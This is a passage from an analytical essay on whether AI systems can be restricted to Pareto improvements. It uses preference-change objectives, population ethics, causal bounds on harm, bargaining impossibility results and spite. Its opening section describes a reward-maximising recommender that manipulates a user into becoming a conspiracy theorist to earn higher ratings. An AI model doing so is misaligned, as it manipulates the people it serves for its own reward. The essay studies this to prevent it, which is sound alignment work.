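Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to maximising the reward a person gives at each moment. Over three steps, such a system would get −100 from the original Bob and then 100 twice from the converted Bob, for a total of 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the system does better by converting him. Under ParetoUD, the original Bob rates all three steps, for a total of −300. Even a 1% chance of a single exposure would score −1 by his ratings, so doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

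In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Carroll and colleagues compare what an AI would do to the men in both examples under eight objectives, which differ in whose ratings count.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
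| Final reward | The self at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The selves that would arise without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The self at each moment, but the AI must not alter how the person would have changed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
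| Myopic reward | The present self, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD leave both men alone whatever their starting point. The constrained objective forbids all influence, including a teacher's. ParetoUD would allow a teacher's influence if every self approved, but that is a demanding condition. Carroll and colleagues give a mathematically identical version of Bob's case in which the AI is a personal trainer who could nudge a tired person into becoming an energetic one. The tired self objects, so ParetoUD again does nothing. ParetoUD gives the same result for the trainer and the conspiracy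 theories because telling them apart requires a judgment about which changes are good for people.

Carroll and colleagues say the rule's main weakness is its conservatism, since in many settings inaction may be the only policy that passes. In an appendix they suggest that designers may not want to use it in practice. They don't think any of the other seven objectives solves the problem, because each can produce a policy that some self rates below having no AI at all. They also raise the possibility that if only inaction passes, nobody should build the system.

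The conservatism probably gets worse as AI improves. A system that can change people in more ways could turn them into more possible selves, and any policy has to satisfy all of them, including those that will never exist. A fanatic whom the AI could create, but never would, can veto a plan that the actual person and all their likely future selves would welcome.

The examples also assume that the AI knows how every possible self would rate everything. Carroll and colleagues admit that nobody knows this, but they think the assumption strengthens their argument, since the problem remains even when the AI knows everybody's preferences.

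### Attempts to go further

Kanwal and Tran build on this model and agree that ParetoUD collapses into inaction. Inaction passes the test because it is being compared with itself. Kanwal and Tran mistakenly attribute this to inaction leaving the person's reward function unchanged, but Carroll and colleagues allow people to change while the AI does nothing.

Kanwal and Tran drop the demand that every self approve. Their AI would estimate a person's well-being, including both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences, and try to raise it within limits on how it may change the person. Under one limit, the AI would measure how strongly the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values conflict at each step, and keep the total below a tolerance that someone sets. Under another, the person looking back at the end should not strongly prefer a different course that was readily available.

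This second limit relies on the final self's judgment, which Carroll and colleagues warn gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. Bob, for example, would approve of his conversion once he had been converted. Kanwal and Tran also want preference change to stay within bounds that prevent manipulation, so the protection has to come from those bounds. But to set them, someone has to judge which kinds of influence are manipulative, and ParetoUD is meant to avoid that judgment.

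Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target of alignment. They propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. An AI tutor could then change what pupils like to read, because that is part of a tutor's role, but could not recruit them into a sect. Kazeev and Phan reply that the negotiation may endorse destructive values if some parties hold them. They propose starting with fixed requirements, such as honesty, and letting people vary the rest.

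### Whose losses count

davidad wrote of improvements for "all citizens", and Eric Drexler of futures in which almost everyone is better off. Neither phrase says whether the rule covers people who have not been born, animals or digital minds. Adding someone to the list can't make a change permissible if a person already on the list loses by it. A longer list therefore forbids more, except that a change which leaves all the original members exactly where they were may now count as an improvement because a new member gains.

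Suppose an AI could irrigate a dry valley by draining a lake and pumping out the groundwater. The welfare of Ada, Ben and Chloe, who live there, would rise from 5 to 6 each. The otters in the lake would die. By 2200 the groundwater would be gone, and Eli would be living in the valley at a welfare of 3. Without the irrigation, Eli would never have existed, and Dina would be living there instead, at a welfare of 9.

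| Who counts | Who loses | Verdict on the irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Nobody | Pareto improvement |
| Everyone who would exist either way | Nobody | Pareto improvement |
| Everyone who would exist in at least one case, with never existing scored as 0 | Dina, from 9 to 0 | Not a Pareto improvement |
| People alive now, plus whoever lives in the valley in 2200 | That position, from 9 to 3 | Not a Pareto improvement |
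| People alive now and animals | The otters | Not a Pareto improvement |

The difficulty with Dina and Eli is Parfit's *non-identity problem*, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit argued that if your parents had conceived even a month later, their child would have been somebody else. Large changes alter who meets whom and when they have children. He asked how many people could truthfully say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. After a couple of centuries, the people living under one policy are almost entirely different from those who would have lived under another.

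So if the rule covers only people who would exist either way, it protects fewer people in each future generation, and eventually almost no one. Eli would not exist without the irrigation, so as long as his life is worth living, it is hard to say that the plan made him worse off.

If never existing counts as a welfare of 0, the rule protects Dina but forbids almost everything. Any large project by an AI would change who is born, and anyone who would have had a good life but is never born because of the project would count as worse off. The rule would forbid handing out free contraceptives for the same reason.

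Parfit's suggestion resembles the fourth row of the table. He held that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one with the lower quality of life is worse. Most people would probably agree that this is a good reason not to drain the lake. But applying it here means comparing Dina's 9 with Eli's 3, and they are different people. A designer who wants the Pareto test to protect the distant future therefore has to bring back interpersonal comparisons. Parfit's principle also doesn't apply when the number of people differs between outcomes, and an AI's projects could easily change how many people live.

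### Animals and digital minds

Counting animals as part of "everyone" would rule out many ordinary activities, since ploughing a field kills mice and rescuing a gazelle deprives a lion of a meal. Freeing a caged hen would still not be a Pareto improvement if the farmer lost money, because the farmer counts too. If the baseline is the present, counting animals protects them from new harms but leaves existing ones in place, just as the same baseline protects theft victims from further losses without returning what was stolen.

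It is also hard to choose a measure of welfare for animals. An AI can watch which perch a hen chooses, but it is unclear what a fully informed hen would want, so the designers would mostly have to judge her welfare from outside. The non-identity problem also arises much faster than with people, because farmers commonly slaughter chickens bred for meat at about six weeks. If a company switches to a breed that grows faster and suffers more, the next flock consists of birds that would not otherwise have existed. Unless their lives are so bad that never existing would have been better, the switch makes no individual chicken worse off.

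Digital minds are computer programs that might have experiences and interests of their own. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss them in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Such minds could multiply very quickly, run much faster than human brains, and perhaps get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. A utilitarian might then want to give them nearly everything. The Pareto test doesn't add up welfare across individuals, so it gives no extra weight to a mind that enjoys things a million times as intensely as Chloe does.

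Shulman and Bostrom worry about one person, one vote when a mind can make thousands of copies of itself. A Pareto requirement gives every mind a veto, so a single copy would be enough to block a change. If the rule counted new minds as soon as they existed, a company could stop a reform by creating one digital mind that the reform would make worse off.

A baseline without superintelligence leads to the opposite problem. The digital minds that the AI creates would not exist in that world, so, like Eli, they have no life there to compare with their own. An AI could create a million of them, put them to work and delete them afterwards without making any of them worse off than at the baseline, unless their lives were worse than never existing. If the rule counted only humans, the AI could do this even if their lives were that bad.

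Shulman and Bostrom also argue that growth would make it easier for humans to share resources with digital minds. They imagine giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might find it nearly as good as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds could make the economy so much larger. Once the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the human share would be at least as large as all the resources humans have today. The Pareto requirement would again not settle how to divide the resources.

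Designers could also decide what digital minds want. If they built minds that wanted only to work for people, those minds would be well off by their actual preferences and probably by their informed ones. An outsider could judge what Jayamma had come to accept by comparing it with her life before the brick kiln, but a mind built for its job has no earlier preferences to compare. Anyone who thinks it is badly off has to rely on a view about what a good life for such a mind would be.

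## Can an AI find out whether anyone has lost?

Even after designers settle the baseline and the measure of welfare, an AI needs evidence that a plan leaves nobody worse off before it can call the plan a Pareto improvement. It can watch what happens to people or ask them.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose an AI tests a treatment for back pain on an enormous number of patients and decides by coin toss who gets it. Within a year, 60% of the treated patients recover, compared with 50% of the untreated. The treatment helps on average, but a Pareto improvement requires that nobody who would have recovered without it failed to recover with it. Each patient is either treated or untreated, so nobody sees both results for the same person.

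Very different populations would produce these same trial results. The table shows three, each with 100 patients.

| | Recover either way | Recover only if treated | Recover only if untreated | Recover neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody harmed | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Some harmed | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Most possible harm | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

In every row, 50 patients recover without treatment and 60 with it. Enrolling more patients can't show which row is correct, because all three predict the same data. At most 40% of patients can be harmed, because anyone harmed must be among the 40% who don't recover with treatment.

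*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the general rule. If a fraction $a$ of people do well untreated and a fraction $b$ do well treated, the fraction harmed is at least $\max(a-b,\,0)$ and at most $\min(a,\,1-b)$. No method can find a narrower range from $a$ and $b$ alone.

Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of them carry a marker in their blood. Among carriers, 90% recover untreated and 80% treated. Among everyone else, 10% recover untreated and 40% treated. The overall recovery rates are still 50% and 60%, but the rule now gives 10% to 20% harmed among carriers and 0% to 10% among the rest, or 5% to 15% overall. The AI has learned that the treatment harms at least one patient in twenty. If it treats only the people without the marker, the range becomes 0% to 5%, and 65% of all patients recover.

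That policy may have harmed nobody, but the AI hasn't proved it. To prove that, it would have to sort people into groups in which either nobody does well without the treatment or everybody does well with it. Patients with a disease that kills everyone left untreated form such a group, since a treatment can't take away a recovery that would never have happened. Few of the changes an AI might make to people's work or towns meet this condition.

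Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on counselling for unemployed people. Switching from private to public counsellors would have slightly raised the share who found work within six months. The data were consistent with no harm when personal details were left out, but including them raised the lower limit on the share harmed above zero. Some people would therefore have missed out on a job because of the switch, though the data weren't enough to identify them.

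An AI could also narrow the range by making assumptions. It could assume that the treatment never harms anyone, which would lower the upper limit to zero, but that assumes what it set out to establish. For a mild recurring complaint such as headaches, it could give the same person the pill in some months and not in others. This works if the headaches don't change over time and the pill has no lasting effect. It wouldn't work for a choice of career, because nobody can try two careers from the same starting point.

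Trials also assume that treating one person doesn't affect another. An AI that took over a country's farms would change wages and food prices for everybody, so there would be no untreated group for comparison.

### Why people have reason to misreport

People often know things about their own losses that no trial would reveal, so the AI could ask them. But if the AI needs their consent and pays those who lose, their answers affect how much they receive.

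*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives the classic result for one seller and one buyer who each know privately what an object is worth to them. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range. Both people care only about their average gain, and either can refuse to take part. If the ranges overlap and no outsider adds money, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

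Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. Both people name a price in secret, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss, a seller who values the object at £30 asks for £45, and a buyer who values it at £50 offers about £41.67. They don't trade, although a price of £40 would have left each of them £10 better off.

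With these ranges, even the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least £25 above the seller's. It captures about 84% of the possible gains but misses about 44% of the worthwhile sales. To guarantee every worthwhile sale, an outsider would have to contribute about £16.67 each time two people bargain, which equals the average gain from trade.

The proof covers every procedure because of the *revelation principle*. A mediator could replace any form of haggling by asking both people for their true values and then playing the strategies they would have played themselves. Neither would gain by lying, because the mediator would then play the wrong strategy for them. If no such mediator can guarantee every worthwhile sale, no form of haggling can either. Even a very intelligent AI mediator faces this limit if it relies on what the two people choose to tell it.

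The result depends on its conditions. If everyone knows that the buyer values the object at more than £60 and the seller at less than £40, both will always accept a fixed price of £50. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which the seller's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4 and the buyer's is equally likely to be 0 or 3. Offering a price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale. Economists are still working out when efficient trade is possible in richer settings. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026), for example, studies two people trading two assets.

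More participants can help in an ordinary market, because a seller who asks too much loses the sale to somebody else. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites several papers showing that trade comes close to full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. But when a plan needs everyone's consent, nobody can replace a person who refuses, so more participants make agreement harder.

### A dam with two residents, and with ten thousand

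Suppose an AI wants to build a dam worth £80 per resident, and can use all of that money to compensate people. Each resident is equally likely to lose £100 or nothing, and only that resident knows which. The AI offers £100 to anyone who claims a loss and shares the rest of the money among those who don't. If the claims exceed the money available, it doesn't build the dam.

With two residents, the fund is £160. If the other resident is honest, someone who loses nothing and admits it gets £80 when the other claims no loss and £60 when the other claims one, for an average of £70. Someone who falsely claims a loss gets £100 half the time and nothing the other half, when both residents claim and the dam isn't built. That averages £50, so a resident who has lost nothing does better by admitting it.

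With 10,000 residents, the fund is £800,000. If everyone is honest, claims come to about £500,000, and each person who loses nothing receives about £60. That person could get £100 instead by making a false claim, which would almost certainly not stop the dam. If everyone reasons this way, claims come to £1,000,000 and the AI doesn't build the dam.

Changing the rule doesn't solve the AI's problem. Once a single answer has almost no effect on the decision, residents will give whichever answer pays most, so in effect the AI has to pay everyone the same. Paying £80 each leaves about half of them £20 worse off, and paying £100 each costs more than the dam is worth.

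Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement. They prove that if each person's gain or loss is private and independent of the others', and the group has to finance any payments itself, the chance of agreeing to an efficient proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. They also construct a case in which this happens even though everybody knows the proposal is efficient.

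Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, relax the independence condition. Their result allows neighbours' losses to be closely related, provided that the losses of people far apart are nearly independent, but it requires the bargaining procedure to treat everyone anonymously. Under these conditions, bargaining in large groups either changes almost nothing or forces a loss on somebody.

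Their real-world example is American oil. Several landowners often sit above one reservoir, and they would get more out of it by managing it as a single field than by racing to pump. Lehrer and Neeman report that in 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery, as many as 60% of Oklahoma's fields and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully under joint management. The owners generally agreed that joint management was more efficient. The delay fits the theory, although legal costs and ordinary distrust may also have contributed.

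### When one objection is enough

Honest objections also become harder to avoid as the number of people grows. If each of 10,000 people independently objects with probability 0.001, the chance that nobody objects is $0.999^{10000}$, or about 0.00005. For 1,000 people it is 37%, and for 100 it is 90%. An even chance of no objection from eight billion people would require each person's chance of objecting to be at most about one in 11.5 billion.

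Assuming independence exaggerates the problem, since people in the same household or trade tend to gain or lose together. But if the 10,000 people were in 1,000 groups of ten who always agreed, the chance that nobody objected would still be only 37%.

Some of these objections will be mistakes. Suppose a plan would benefit all eleven members of a committee, but each member's private evidence is right only 70% of the time. If each votes on that evidence alone, a majority will approve the plan about 92% of the time, but all eleven will approve it only about 2% of the time.

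Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, propose a voting rule for groups that want a reform only if it is a Pareto improvement. Members can vote yes, no or veto, and the reform passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. Someone with weak evidence against the reform can vote no without blocking it, while someone who is sure to lose can still stop it. In their model this protects minorities as well as unanimity does, and it combines what people know at least as well as majority rule. An AI could use the same ballot, but the residents near the dam would gain by threatening a veto because they could negotiate payments, which the committee members in the model don't do.

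### Can AI agents bargain it out?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts by private deals if rights were clear and bargaining took little effort or money. Several recent writers expect AI to make bargaining that easy. In a programme thesis for ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines AI agents that represent people faithfully and negotiate and check agreements for them.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines a delivery lorry whose agent must pay more to enter a street where a child has asthma. The agent either pays or sends the lorry by another route. Today it would cost far too much to find the affected households and agree a price with each. An AI could make this affordable, and many changes that now leave someone worse off because they don't receive a small payment could become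 Pareto improvements.

Holdouts are harder to deal with. For a developer who needs every homeowner's consent, Krier suggests that each owner privately enter the lowest sum they would accept. Software would combine these sums into a single offer that pays every owner the same price. He argues that overstating the figure wouldn't increase anyone's payment and "just risks killing the deal".

Suppose 99 owners would accept £10,000 each and one would need £50,000. Their losses total £1,040,000. The lowest common price they would all accept is £50,000, which costs £5,000,000 in total, so a developer who expects to gain £2,000,000 would not go ahead, even though everybody told the truth. Sharing out £1,040,000 equally gives each owner £10,400 and leaves the owner who needs £50,000 worse off by £39,600. Paying each owner their own figure would cost the least, but it would reward owners for exaggerating.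 The common price also gives the owner with the highest minimum a reason to exaggerate, since that figure sets the price.

Krier also proposes charging people a percentage of the price they claim. At 1%, an owner who demanded £500,000 would pay £5,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but an owner who honestly valued the view at £500,000 would pay the same and could end up worse off than if the developer had never come. The charge avoids the impossibility results by dropping the condition that people can refuse at no cost, but a Pareto requirement includes that condition. Krier acknowledges that even with agents, society must still choose who starts with which rights.

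Economists who study AI agents are more cautious. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the economics of AI, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents will make it much cheaper to learn people's preferences and enforce contracts. But they also expect some agents to withhold information to get better prices, and they don't think efficiency is guaranteed when the parties know different things. Agents can also hold out more easily than human negotiators, because they don't get tired and can continue for as long as somebody pays for computing. A loyal agent might exaggerate its owner's losses more convincingly than the owner could.

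Sometimes bargaining fails because people do better by staying away. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) study goods that can be withheld from non-payers, such as a private road. Even with clear rights and free bargaining, someone may prefer to let others build the road and negotiate access afterwards. If enough people wait, too little gets built.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another case. When a firm replaces workers with AI, demand for other firms' products falls. The firms might all gain by agreeing to automate less, but each would then profit by breaking the agreement. The paper concludes that this incentive remains even if negotiation costs nothing.

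Binding contracts might help here, and AI could make them easier to write and enforce. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test of whether self-interested AI agents cooperate in a bargaining task when they can write and carry out their own contracts. A contract can stop a firm from breaking an agreement, but it can't make the firm sign one or make a resident admit to having lost nothing.

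### Insurance and luck

An AI could also avoid relying on anyone's claims. If the dam were worth £120 per resident instead of £80, the AI could pay everyone £100 without asking who had lost, and money would be left over. This works when the gains are large and no one could lose more than the payment. It fails if even one resident would lose something they value more, such as a family grave. The method suits small financial losses, and an AI that made society much richer could use it often.

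Insurance is cheaper because it pays only those who lose, but the insurer has to check the claims. A photograph can show that a field flooded, but not how much someone misses a view. An outside subsidy can solve the seller's and buyer's problem, but any loss to whoever funds it counts too. An AI could fund the subsidy with wealth from its own inventions, if nobody else was entitled to that wealth.

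Some losses also even out by chance. Suppose an AI makes many unrelated decisions, each giving every person an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1. One decision leaves about half of 10,000 people worse off. After ten decisions, about 550 people are behind overall. After a hundred, the chance that even one of them is behind is less than one in a thousand. So an AI that had to pass the Pareto test only on all its decisions together would usually succeed, while one that had to pass it on each decision would do nothing. But this depends on the losses falling on different people each time. If the AI keeps replacing the same workers, their losses add up.

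### What better prediction could do

A sufficiently capable AI might not need to ask people. In a simulation by Kallus, the possible share of people harmed narrowed from a range of 0–50% to a single value, 25%, as personal characteristics became better predictors of the outcome. If an AI could forecast with at least 99% confidence how each person would fare in just one of the two worlds, the range would be at most one percentage point wide, compared with forty in the back-pain trial. Among 10,000 people, that would still leave up to 100 cases unsettled. Where an outcome depends on chance, such as whether someone catches an infection that winter, extra intelligence won't narrow the range any further.

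To learn to make these forecasts, the AI would also need data from people who had lived in each world. It can run more trials of a treatment, but for a change that affects everyone at once, it would have to rely on its own model of how society works.

Better prediction could weaken the bargaining results too, because they assume that people have private information. Economists already have a partial remedy for private information. If a resident whose garden would flood expects the neighbours' gardens to flood as well, the AI can offer bets on what the neighbours will report, with terms that make honesty the best choice. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that this would work in large groups, because the organiser would have to keep track of what each person believes about each of the others, which they think would take too much effort. A powerful AI might manage it. But two residents with identical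 gardens can hold different beliefs about their neighbours, and an honest resident can still lose a bet and end up worse off.

An AI that could infer people's losses from their behaviour wouldn't need bets. But it would have to watch people closely, perhaps by reading their diaries, which a boundary constraint might forbid. Residents who knew how it worked would also change their behaviour to make their losses look larger, for example by taking up gardening the year before the dam was built. And if the AI underestimated someone's loss, that person would find it hard to correct the mistake. A resident who would lose £100, but whose loss the AI estimates at £20, can only insist that the figure is too low, and anyone who simply wants more money can do the same.

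## What if some people object to others gaining?

The residents near the dam stand to lose money or a garden. Other people object even though they lose nothing themselves, because they don't want somebody else to be better off. If an AI measures welfare by satisfied preferences, a hostile preference counts like any other, so anything that pleases a person's enemy makes that person worse off.

Thomas Cederborg, who raised the problem of the fanatic in davidad's lottery, thinks that people who object to others gaining make a Pareto requirement impossible to meet. davidad's narrower proposal stops the fanatic from hurting anyone, because it allows only Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. In the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems*, Cederborg replies that it also rules out every other action. He imagines two men, Gregg and Jeff, who both believe that heretics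 must be punished but define heresy differently. Everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them. The heretic loses if the AI punishes him, and Gregg or Jeff loses if it improves the heretic's life. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg concludes that for a large group of people "no possible action will ever be a Pareto Improvement".

He includes inaction. An idle AI passes most filters because it leaves the world unchanged. But if the baseline is a world without the AI, even an idle AI is a change, and someone who thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics could regard it as a disgrace.

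### Nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes

A commenter replied with an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic want cake, but the fanatic loses as much from each cake that goes to a heretic as he gains from one of his own. An AI can make twenty cakes. If it gives one to each heretic and eleven to the fanatic, everyone gains, because the fanatic still comes out 2 ahead after losing 9 of his 11. The commenter admits that the split isn't especially fair.

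The example works for any finite amount of spite, because the AI can give the heretics a little cake and compensate the fanatic with the rest. If he loses $s$ from each cake that a heretic gets, the heretics can have up to $20/(1+s)$ cakes in total without making him worse off. That is ten cakes if $s$ is 1, five if $s$ is 3 and one if $s$ is 19. The drawback is that the most hateful person gets the most cake, and so would anyone who convincingly pretended to be hateful.

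### When two people hate each other

Compensation is harder when hostility is mutual, because paying one man offends the other. Let $g$ be the change in what Gregg has and $j$ the change in what Jeff has. Gregg judges a change by $g - aj$ and Jeff by $j - bg$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that measure their spite. If $a$ is 0.5, Gregg would give up one unit to make Jeff lose two.

Suppose both men would gain. Gregg accepts the change if $g/j$ is at least $a$, and Jeff accepts it if $g/j$ is at most $1/b$. Some ratio satisfies both only if $a \leq 1/b$, which means

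$$ab \leq 1.$$

When $ab$ is exactly 1, the only acceptable ratio leaves both men indifferent, so a real improvement is possible only if $ab$ is below 1. If both men would lose, the inequalities reverse, and both can welcome the change only if $ab$ is above 1.

| Change in what Gregg and Jeff have | Gregg's and Jeff's verdicts if $a=0.5$, $b=1.5$ | Gregg's and Jeff's verdicts if $a=b=2$ |
|---|---|---|
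| +6 and +10 | +1 and +1: passes | −14 and −2: fails |
| +8 and +8 | +4 and −4: fails | −8 and −8: fails |
| −10 and −10 | −5 and +5: fails | +10 and +10: passes |

With the milder spite, the AI has to produce sixteen units to make each man one unit better off by his own measure, and an equal split wouldn't work because Jeff is the more spiteful of the two. With the stronger spite, an AI that sought Pareto improvements could burn down both men's houses with their approval. Making more of everything wouldn't help, because only the ratio between their gains matters, so Eric Drexler's argument from abundance doesn't apply to people like this.

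The same threshold appears in *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023), where each person's welfare depends on the other's welfare rather than on what the other has. Jeff's good fortune annoys Gregg, Gregg's annoyance pleases Jeff, and so on. If the product of their spite is below 1, these reactions shrink toward zero, and the two men accept the same changes as in the calculation above. This holds even if one of them is very spiteful, as long as the other's spite is weak enough.

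The commenter with the cakes also cited a survey in which more than 20% of people agreed that they would take a punch to make somebody they disliked take two. Anyone who meant it would have a spite of at least 0.5. If two enemies each had a spite of 0.5, the product would be 0.25, which leaves plenty of room for mutual gains. People can agree with a survey statement without having to act on it, so the share who would actually take the punch may be lower.

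Even extreme spite doesn't produce Cederborg's empty set if it is finite. Suppose Gregg and Jeff both have a spite of 2, and everyone else is a heretic to one of them. The AI takes 10 from each man and gives a total of 4 to the other people Gregg hates and 4 to the other people Jeff hates. Gregg loses 10, gains 20 from Jeff's loss and loses 8 from the other heretics' gains, so he is 2 ahead. So is Jeff, and everybody else has gained as well. In this model, some Pareto improvement always exists unless $ab$, the product of the two men's spite levels, is exactly 1, but most people might find that improvement repugnant.

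### Objections that no payment can meet

Cederborg's argument depends on a different kind of person, whom he calls Bob. Bob thinks a powerful AI is unethical if it lets heretics escape punishment. He would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, however much he would gain from it.

Gregg's loss in the calculation shrinks as Jeff's gain shrinks, so the AI can always compensate Gregg if Jeff's gain is small enough. Bob's loss from living under an unethical AI is the same size whether the AI bakes one cake or ends all disease. If that loss is 101 and nothing the AI could give him is worth more than 100 to him, the AI can't compensate him, even though his loss is finite. Bob and one heretic who objects to being punished are then enough to rule out any Pareto improvement.

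Cederborg argues that Bob's morality consists of common attitudes. Many people think that someone with the power to stop a wrong has a duty to do so, that some acts define a person whatever they do later, and that it matters who is in charge. The commenter suggested that Bob might change his mind if he knew more and had thought longer. Cederborg answered that Bob's position is a value, not a belief, so new facts needn't change it. The commenter also suggested that the AI could hand over to AIs that were unable to punish anyone and so had no duty to, but Bob would see creating them as another way of neglecting the duty.

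The commenter at first gave a 20% chance that such people leave no Pareto improvements, but later agreed that Cederborg was right if the baseline is a world without the AI. He then proposed changing the baseline to what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. Bob could no longer complain that the AI exists, because it exists in the baseline too. Cederborg replied with a second Bob, who doesn't think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything. This Bob finds the baseline acceptable and thinks any action by the AI would make things worse. The commenter found him much less convincing than the first Bob.

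Cederborg's argument holds if some people object to others gaining. He doesn't show how many do, but he needs only one, and even if one person in a billion objects, there is probably at least one among eight billion people. A designer who wants to keep the rule can't reasonably hope that nobody like Bob exists, and has to decide whether Bob's objection should count.

### Prude, Lewd and one copy of a book

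Objections can cause trouble even when nobody wants to hurt anyone. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved a theorem about this, the impossibility of a Paretian liberal. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) retells his example, in which two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good. Next he would prefer to read it himself, and he would least like nobody to read it.

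A liberal holds that people should decide what they themselves read. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. It follows that Lewd reading it is better than Prude reading it. But both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, which makes the ranking circular.

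*Single-crossing dominance* (2019) presents Sen's liberalism as a weak requirement that at least two people each decide one matter personal to them, such as the colour of their own wallpaper. Sen proved that no method of turning people's preferences into a social ranking can meet this requirement, respect unanimous preferences and work for every possible set of preferences. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) describes the conflict as a violation of acyclicity, the condition that a ranking must not go round in a circle.

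An AI that combines boundary constraints with a Pareto filter seems to have the same two commitments, but it only has to compare each outcome with a baseline and refuse some actions, not rank every outcome. If nobody is reading the book, either change would make Prude worse off, so the AI does nothing. If Prude is reading it, either change would make Lewd worse off, so the AI does nothing, though Prude can close the book himself. If Lewd is reading it, giving it to Prude would please them both, but the AI can't make Prude read, so it has to wait for his agreement. These rules can't conflict because they only forbid actions, so the AI can always obey all of them by doing nothing.

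The conflict comes back if the Pareto requirement is an aim. When Lewd has the book, the AI would have a duty to get Prude to read it and a duty not to force him, and its designers would have to decide which comes first. If boundaries come first, the AI leaves both men with an outcome they like less than another it could have brought about. The men could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't, but once Lewd had given it up, Prude would prefer not to read it, so someone would have to watch him to make sure he did.

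Sen's theorem applies more directly to training methods that score every possible answer, because the scores rank all the answers against one another. Sen proved that no method of ranking can always meet his conditions. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to training a chatbot on people's ratings, which teach it, for instance, whether to take a side on a political question or call it complicated.

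For the AI with a filter, the main problem is instead that one person's disapproval can stop it from helping another. Suppose nobody is reading the book and Lewd asks the AI to fetch it from the library. Prude would be worse off if Lewd read it, so the filter blocks the request. The boundary constraint protects Lewd from interference but doesn't entitle him to the AI's help. He can still walk to the library, but if AI systems ran the libraries, bookshops and delivery vans, Prude's disapproval would determine what Lewd could read.

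### Caring about rank

People can also object to someone else's gain because they care about how they compare with others. Economists call things like status, whose value depends on how much other people have, *positional goods*. Markey-Towler argues that because of these goods, no change counts as a Pareto improvement. Suppose people care only about what they have divided by the average. Among three people, these ratios always add up to three, so one person's ratio can rise only if another's falls. Every state of society is then Pareto optimal, and Markey-Towler concludes that this is true of the real world.

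His evidence is that people compare themselves with others, which doesn't show that they care about nothing else. Suppose instead that a person's welfare is

$$\ln x_i - s\,\ln \bar{x},$$

where $x_i$ is what the person has, $\bar{x}$ is the average and $s$ is the importance of rank, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who cares about nothing else. If the average grows $M$-fold, nobody is worse off as long as each person's holdings grow at least $M^s$-fold. With thousandfold growth, each person needs about 32 times as much as before if $s$ is 0.5, and about 500 times as much if $s$ is 0.9.

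This concern with rank makes the Pareto test stricter about distribution, so it can partly replace a rule about fair shares. In the earlier example of a weak Pareto improvement, Ada gets ten units while Ben and Chloe are left with five each. That now fails for any $s$ above 0, because the average rises while Ben and Chloe gain nothing. Drexler's 90/10 split after thousandfold growth, which leaves the poorer party 200 times richer, passes only if $s$ is below about 0.77.

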